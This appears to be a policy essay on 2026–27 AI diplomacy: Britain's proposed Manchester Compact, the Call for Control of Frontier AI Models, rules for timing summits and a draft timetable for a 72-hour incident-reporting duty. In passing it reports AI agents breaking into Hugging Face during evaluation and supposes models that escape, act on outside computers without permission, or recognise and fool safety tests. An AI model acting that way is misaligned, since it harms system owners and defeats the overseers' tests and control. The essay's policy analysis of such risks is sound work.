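The hosts in Geneva have more freedom than France had. The Seoul ministers left France a plan to define thresholds for severe risk, but the New Delhi declaration left Switzerland no comparable negotiation to finish.

Britain has the most ambitious plan. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and be kept out of the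 hands of bad actors. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the dates of the Manchester summit.

On the five-level scale of prior agreement, Britain has stated its aims but the other members have not yet accepted them. The government promised that its AI Security Institute would publish draft international standards before the Miami summit, where Burnham will outline his ideas. The institute may not want those standards to be compulsory. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that it was not trying to impose requirements on developers, although the practices it worked out with them could later inform formal standards.

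Burnham told the UN in September that small G20 working groups had succeeded in setting principles during the 2008 financial crisis, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). Small working groups are a sensible way to draft a text, but the comparison makes Britain's chances of success look better than they are. Nearly every G20 economy was already in trouble in 2008, whereas the dispute over AI may not yet be ripe in Zartman's sense.

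The American president is the most obvious obstacle. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. His talk of "joint guardrails" after Shenzhen suggests he may have softened. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on preventing loss of control, but needs the support of both the United States and China.

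### The Call for Control beside the Carolina Principles

Nineteen days after the ministers' meeting in North Carolina, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Its 22 signatories want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want UN members to explore a new international institution that would set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed, and that the text did not specify the thresholds.

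The two texts are in tension, yet some governments support both. Australia, Canada, Germany, Türkiye and the EU belong to the G20, whose members endorsed the Carolina Principles unanimously, and their leaders or ministers also signed the Call. They can defend this by pointing out that the Call only proposes to "explore" an institution, and that the Carolina Principles leave room for new rules where existing law falls short. A duty to report escaped AI agents could fit both texts if reports in each country went to an existing regulator. Compulsory testing of every frontier model would be much harder to reconcile with the light-touch approach.

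A coalition text can give negotiators at a wider summit a starting point. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, hoped that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take up the Call, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, preferred a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody (he probably had Trump in mind) would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved.

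It can also hinder agreement. At Copenhagen in 2009, some governments objected to the accord because they had not helped write it. The G20 had a similar quarrel in 2025, when envoys drafted the Johannesburg declaration without the United States. Dawn's *G20 nations adopt declaration without US input* reports that a South African spokesperson said the declaration "can't be renegotiated" and a White House official called the process "shameful". South Africa signed the Call, but Menéndez's *G20 en Doral* reports that the country is not among those invited to Miami, so it cannot argue for the Call there.

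The Call is therefore more likely to help if its signatories treat it as a draft that outsiders may change. The Copenhagen text was formally adopted only after every country had had a chance to take part. Britain's absence from the list may even be useful, because Burnham has presented his country as an honest broker. But Britain also says it wants a regulatory "coalition of the willing", as The National reported. If Washington and Beijing see the Manchester Compact as that coalition's programme, Burnham will find it harder to act as a broker.

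### Four rules for choosing a date

With a *fixed calendar*, leaders meet on a set day whatever their officials have achieved. Ministries know when their leader will need a position, and companies know when they must show results. Velasco and colleagues credit the rhythm of the early AI summits with turning discussion into firm commitments, since companies promised in Seoul to present their safety frameworks in Paris.

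The disadvantage is that the date stays fixed however quickly the technology develops. Burnham himself accepted that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A deadline also has little force unless somebody must answer in person for missing it. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, as MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reported. With four weeks left, governments have not reached such an agreement.

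With a *conditional date*, leaders would meet only after officials had, for example, agreed on what counts as a reportable incident. This would protect leaders from another failed summit like Hanoi. The condition must be hard to meet by cheating. Officials told to reduce a draft to five disputed passages could simply delete everything difficult, but a successful trial of an alert system would be hard to fake. However, any government that dislikes the summit can prevent it by telling its officials to make no progress. Even willing officials may let the work slip without a deadline, as American and Chinese officials seem to have done in the summer of 2026.

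Leaders could also hold an *opening summit followed by a concluding one*. This gives officials a mandate and a deadline, provided the leaders fix the second date before they leave the first meeting. The interval should be short enough that the same leaders are likely to attend both, probably about a year. The Miami summit could serve as the opening summit with little extra work if leaders there agreed one sentence asking their officials to draft rules on incident reporting for Manchester. If they don't, Britain could ask for the same mandate in a video call early in 2027.

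Governments would hold a *triggered meeting*, which has no set date, when a serious incident occurred or a model crossed a capability threshold, as the Call's signatories propose. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has supported the idea. Leaders would have a pressing reason to meet, and nobody would have to guess a year ahead how fast AI would advance.

It would be hard to decide that the moment has come. The developer and its home government would usually know first, and they would have the strongest motive to deny it. An outside body could decide only if it had access to unreleased models, which neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to grant soon.

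Tests can also be wrong. Suppose government institutes test 40 harmless models a year, and each test has a 2% chance of wrongly showing that a model has crossed the threshold. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. If a second institute has to confirm every result, and the two institutes' errors are independent, the chance drops to under 2%. But requiring confirmation makes real crossings easier to miss. If each test detects 80% of them, both tests will detect only 64%. A model that recognises tests could also fool both institutes.

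A trigger would therefore work better for meetings of officials than of presidents. Technical staff could talk within a day of any alert, and call in ministers or leaders only if they found something that needed a political decision. A false alarm would then take up a weekend for only a few people.

The best way to combine these rules for 2027 is probably to keep the Manchester summit's date fixed, let its purpose depend on what officials have finished by then, and have a separate procedure for emergencies. No government could then prevent the meeting by stalling, and leaders would not have to present an unfinished text as complete.

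### Reforming the summit series

Better organisation might make all of these rules more effective. When Velasco and colleagues wrote their memo, the AI summits relied heavily on each host's ability to arrange a complicated event quickly.

The memo recommends that a core group of leading AI countries choose each host from the bidders two years in advance, rotating between regions where possible. The previous, current and next hosts would work together as a "troika". A small team would stay on from one summit to the next, and each host would add its own staff. The memo also considers a fully independent secretariat inside an international organisation, but favours starting small and expanding the team if the summits grow.

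The summits would have two tracks. The first would cover the governance of advanced AI, and countries would qualify for it through, for example, their technical ability or their legal authority over leading developers. The main AI companies would also take part, perhaps as observers. The second track would cover the use of AI in the public interest and be open to many more countries. The core group would set the first track's agenda in a multi-year plan, and the host would set the second's.

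Such a team might have continued the work on thresholds that ministers began in Seoul and nobody finished. It could have written a first draft over the summer and given it to the French. It would also help in 2027, because Swiss and British officials could agree that the Geneva summit would focus on companies' promises and the Manchester summit on governments' promises.

But the memo gives each host the final say over its summit's results, so France could still have dropped the thresholds. The core group would also be hard to manage. Any sensible criteria would admit the United States and China, and the head of the American delegation in New Delhi rejected global governance of AI altogether. Excluding either country would make agreement easier but leave many of the most important developers outside it.

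### Can better summits overcome opposed interests?

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper published in March 2026, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues doubt that better-designed summits can solve the problem. They argue that the United States has no reason to limit its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. They also think China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to its models' confidential weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Smaller powers depend on both countries for technology and worry about losing it. On this view, governments may make rapid progress only after a crisis has made inaction unacceptable.

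Events since March partly support Wilkinson and colleagues. The breach at Hugging Face came before most of the diplomacy of autumn 2026, including the Call, and in September the American and Chinese presidents agreed to create an incident channel. None of this has yet produced a binding limit on developers. Wilkinson and colleagues could reply that the breach did too little damage to count as a crisis. That may be true, but it makes their argument hard to test, because anyone can explain inaction after an incident by saying it was too small.

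The argument is also stronger for some agreements than for others. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that limited coordination is possible in narrow areas. A government can report an incident without handing over a model's weights or slowing its own companies, so opposed interests are less of an obstacle to a reporting rule than to a limit on training.

### Is waiting for a crisis a defensible plan?

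Waiting for a crisis would be a poor plan. The crisis might be irreversible, particularly if people lost control of a highly capable system. Even a smaller disaster could divide governments, as the U-2 incident did when it wrecked the Paris summit of 1960. If a Chinese company's AI agent shut down American hospitals, Congress might prefer sanctions to a treaty.

Disasters lead to reform less often than the best-known cases suggest, because people remember the crises that created institutions and tend to forget those that created nothing. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks. They also discuss COVID-19, when the global response was disjointed.

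But Wilkinson and colleagues advise governments to prepare before a crisis. They found that responses to past crises worked best when the institutions, expertise and monitoring already existed. They want "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks, made of separate parts that governments could adopt quickly, with the unacceptable risks defined in advance. They also want a formal role for testing institutes in emergencies and technical means of shutting down a dangerous model.

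The Chernobyl disaster shows how a prepared text can speed up agreement. In early 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on which nuclear accidents governments should report to their neighbours, and how. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days. That summer, government experts used the guidelines to draft a binding convention in about four weeks, and governments adopted it in September, five months after the accident. Without the guidelines, they would have had to argue about basic definitions while public attention was fading.

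The same case shows the limits of preparation. The convention required countries to notify each other of accidents, which is fairly easy to accept after a disaster, but left reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary. Governments did not adopt a general treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994. They would probably also accept the least demanding parts of a prepared AI text first. The text might also be written for the wrong crisis. Rules for tracing an escaped agent, for example, would help little if AI trading systems caused a financial crash.

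Some critics see international negotiation as a distraction, and they are right that domestic law need not wait for a summit. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, warned that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws and hold developers liable, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute went further and called on every country to license AI systems immediately and halt work on AI that improves itself. But domestic law cannot replace an international agreement on incidents, because no country's law can make a foreign government pass on a warning.

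### A timetable for incident reporting

Incident reporting is probably the easiest of Burnham's guardrails to turn into terms of an agreement, because American and Chinese officials already have a channel to build and a coalition has produced some wording. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty participants for the Paris Call for AI Safety, whose signatories promised to strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, and to study a mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad de la IA* (2026).

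NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the leaders of six countries among the signatories. Burnham and the American Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but neither Britain nor the United States is on the list, and nor is any Chinese company. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The Paris Call therefore states an aim, but others would still have to set the terms.

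The following hypothetical timetable uses the earlier example of a duty to report within 72 hours any case in which a model acts on outside computers without permission. Each level of agreement has a deadline in 2027 and a fallback.

| Deadline | Level | What officials must have | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of January | Agenda | Every G20 sherpa's consent to put the subject before leaders | Willing governments negotiate separately and keep the others informed |
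| End of March | Facts | A joint account of ten past incidents by government testing institutes | Institutes publish separate accounts, and negotiators keep only the types of incident that all accept |
| End of May | Aims | A page on what the reports are for | Negotiators go straight to the terms if governments can accept the same rule for different reasons |
| Mid-September | Terms | A full draft, and the results of at least one mock alert | Manchester becomes an opening summit |
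| End of October | Finished text and verification | No brackets, named offices, and rules for inspecting logs | Leaders adopt the duty for a one-year trial and set a date for the inspection rules |

The dates are worked out backwards from the summit. Governments need about four weeks beforehand to get approval from their ministries and consult legislators. Inspection is likely to be the most contentious subject, so negotiators have six weeks for it after agreeing the other terms. The mock alert has to take place during the summer, while negotiators can still change a time limit that proves unrealistic.

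The UN dialogue in May fits the third deadline. Countries outside the G20 could comment on the aims there before the terms are settled, which would reduce the risk of objections like those governments raised at Copenhagen. The UN panel's new report should be available by then and could be used to correct the institutes' account of past incidents. No deadline in this timetable is tied to the Geneva summit, but the AI summits attract the companies that would have to file the reports. If the date allows, developers at Geneva could promise to test the draft form.

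Fallbacks matter because small risks of delay add up. If officials have an independent 80% chance of meeting each deadline, they will meet all five only about 33% of the time. In practice, a delay at one stage makes a delay at the next more likely, although officials can sometimes catch up. Either way, a host who plans only for meeting every deadline will probably have to improvise by the autumn.

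The September fallback needs the most discipline, because Britain would have to announce by about the beginning of October that leaders were coming to give negotiators a mandate, and say when a finished draft was expected. If it waited until the last night of the Manchester summit to describe the meeting as a first step, critics could reasonably treat it as a failed attempt to conclude an agreement.

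The first fallback, a separate agreement among willing governments, would lose most of its value if the United States stayed out, because many of the leading developers are American. The coalition could require reports from any company that sells AI services on its territory, but it might learn little about accidents with unreleased models. The draft is therefore worth adjusting to suit Washington. It could let each country choose an existing regulator to receive reports, in keeping with the Carolina Principles, and it could protect trade secrets. Negotiators should be much more reluctant to exclude unreleased models, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still under evaluation.

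An emergency could also force an earlier decision. If an AI agent disabled a hospital network in several countries in August 2027, officials would have a nearly complete draft but probably no agreement on inspections. Ministers could adopt the duty to notify within days and leave inspections for the Manchester summit.
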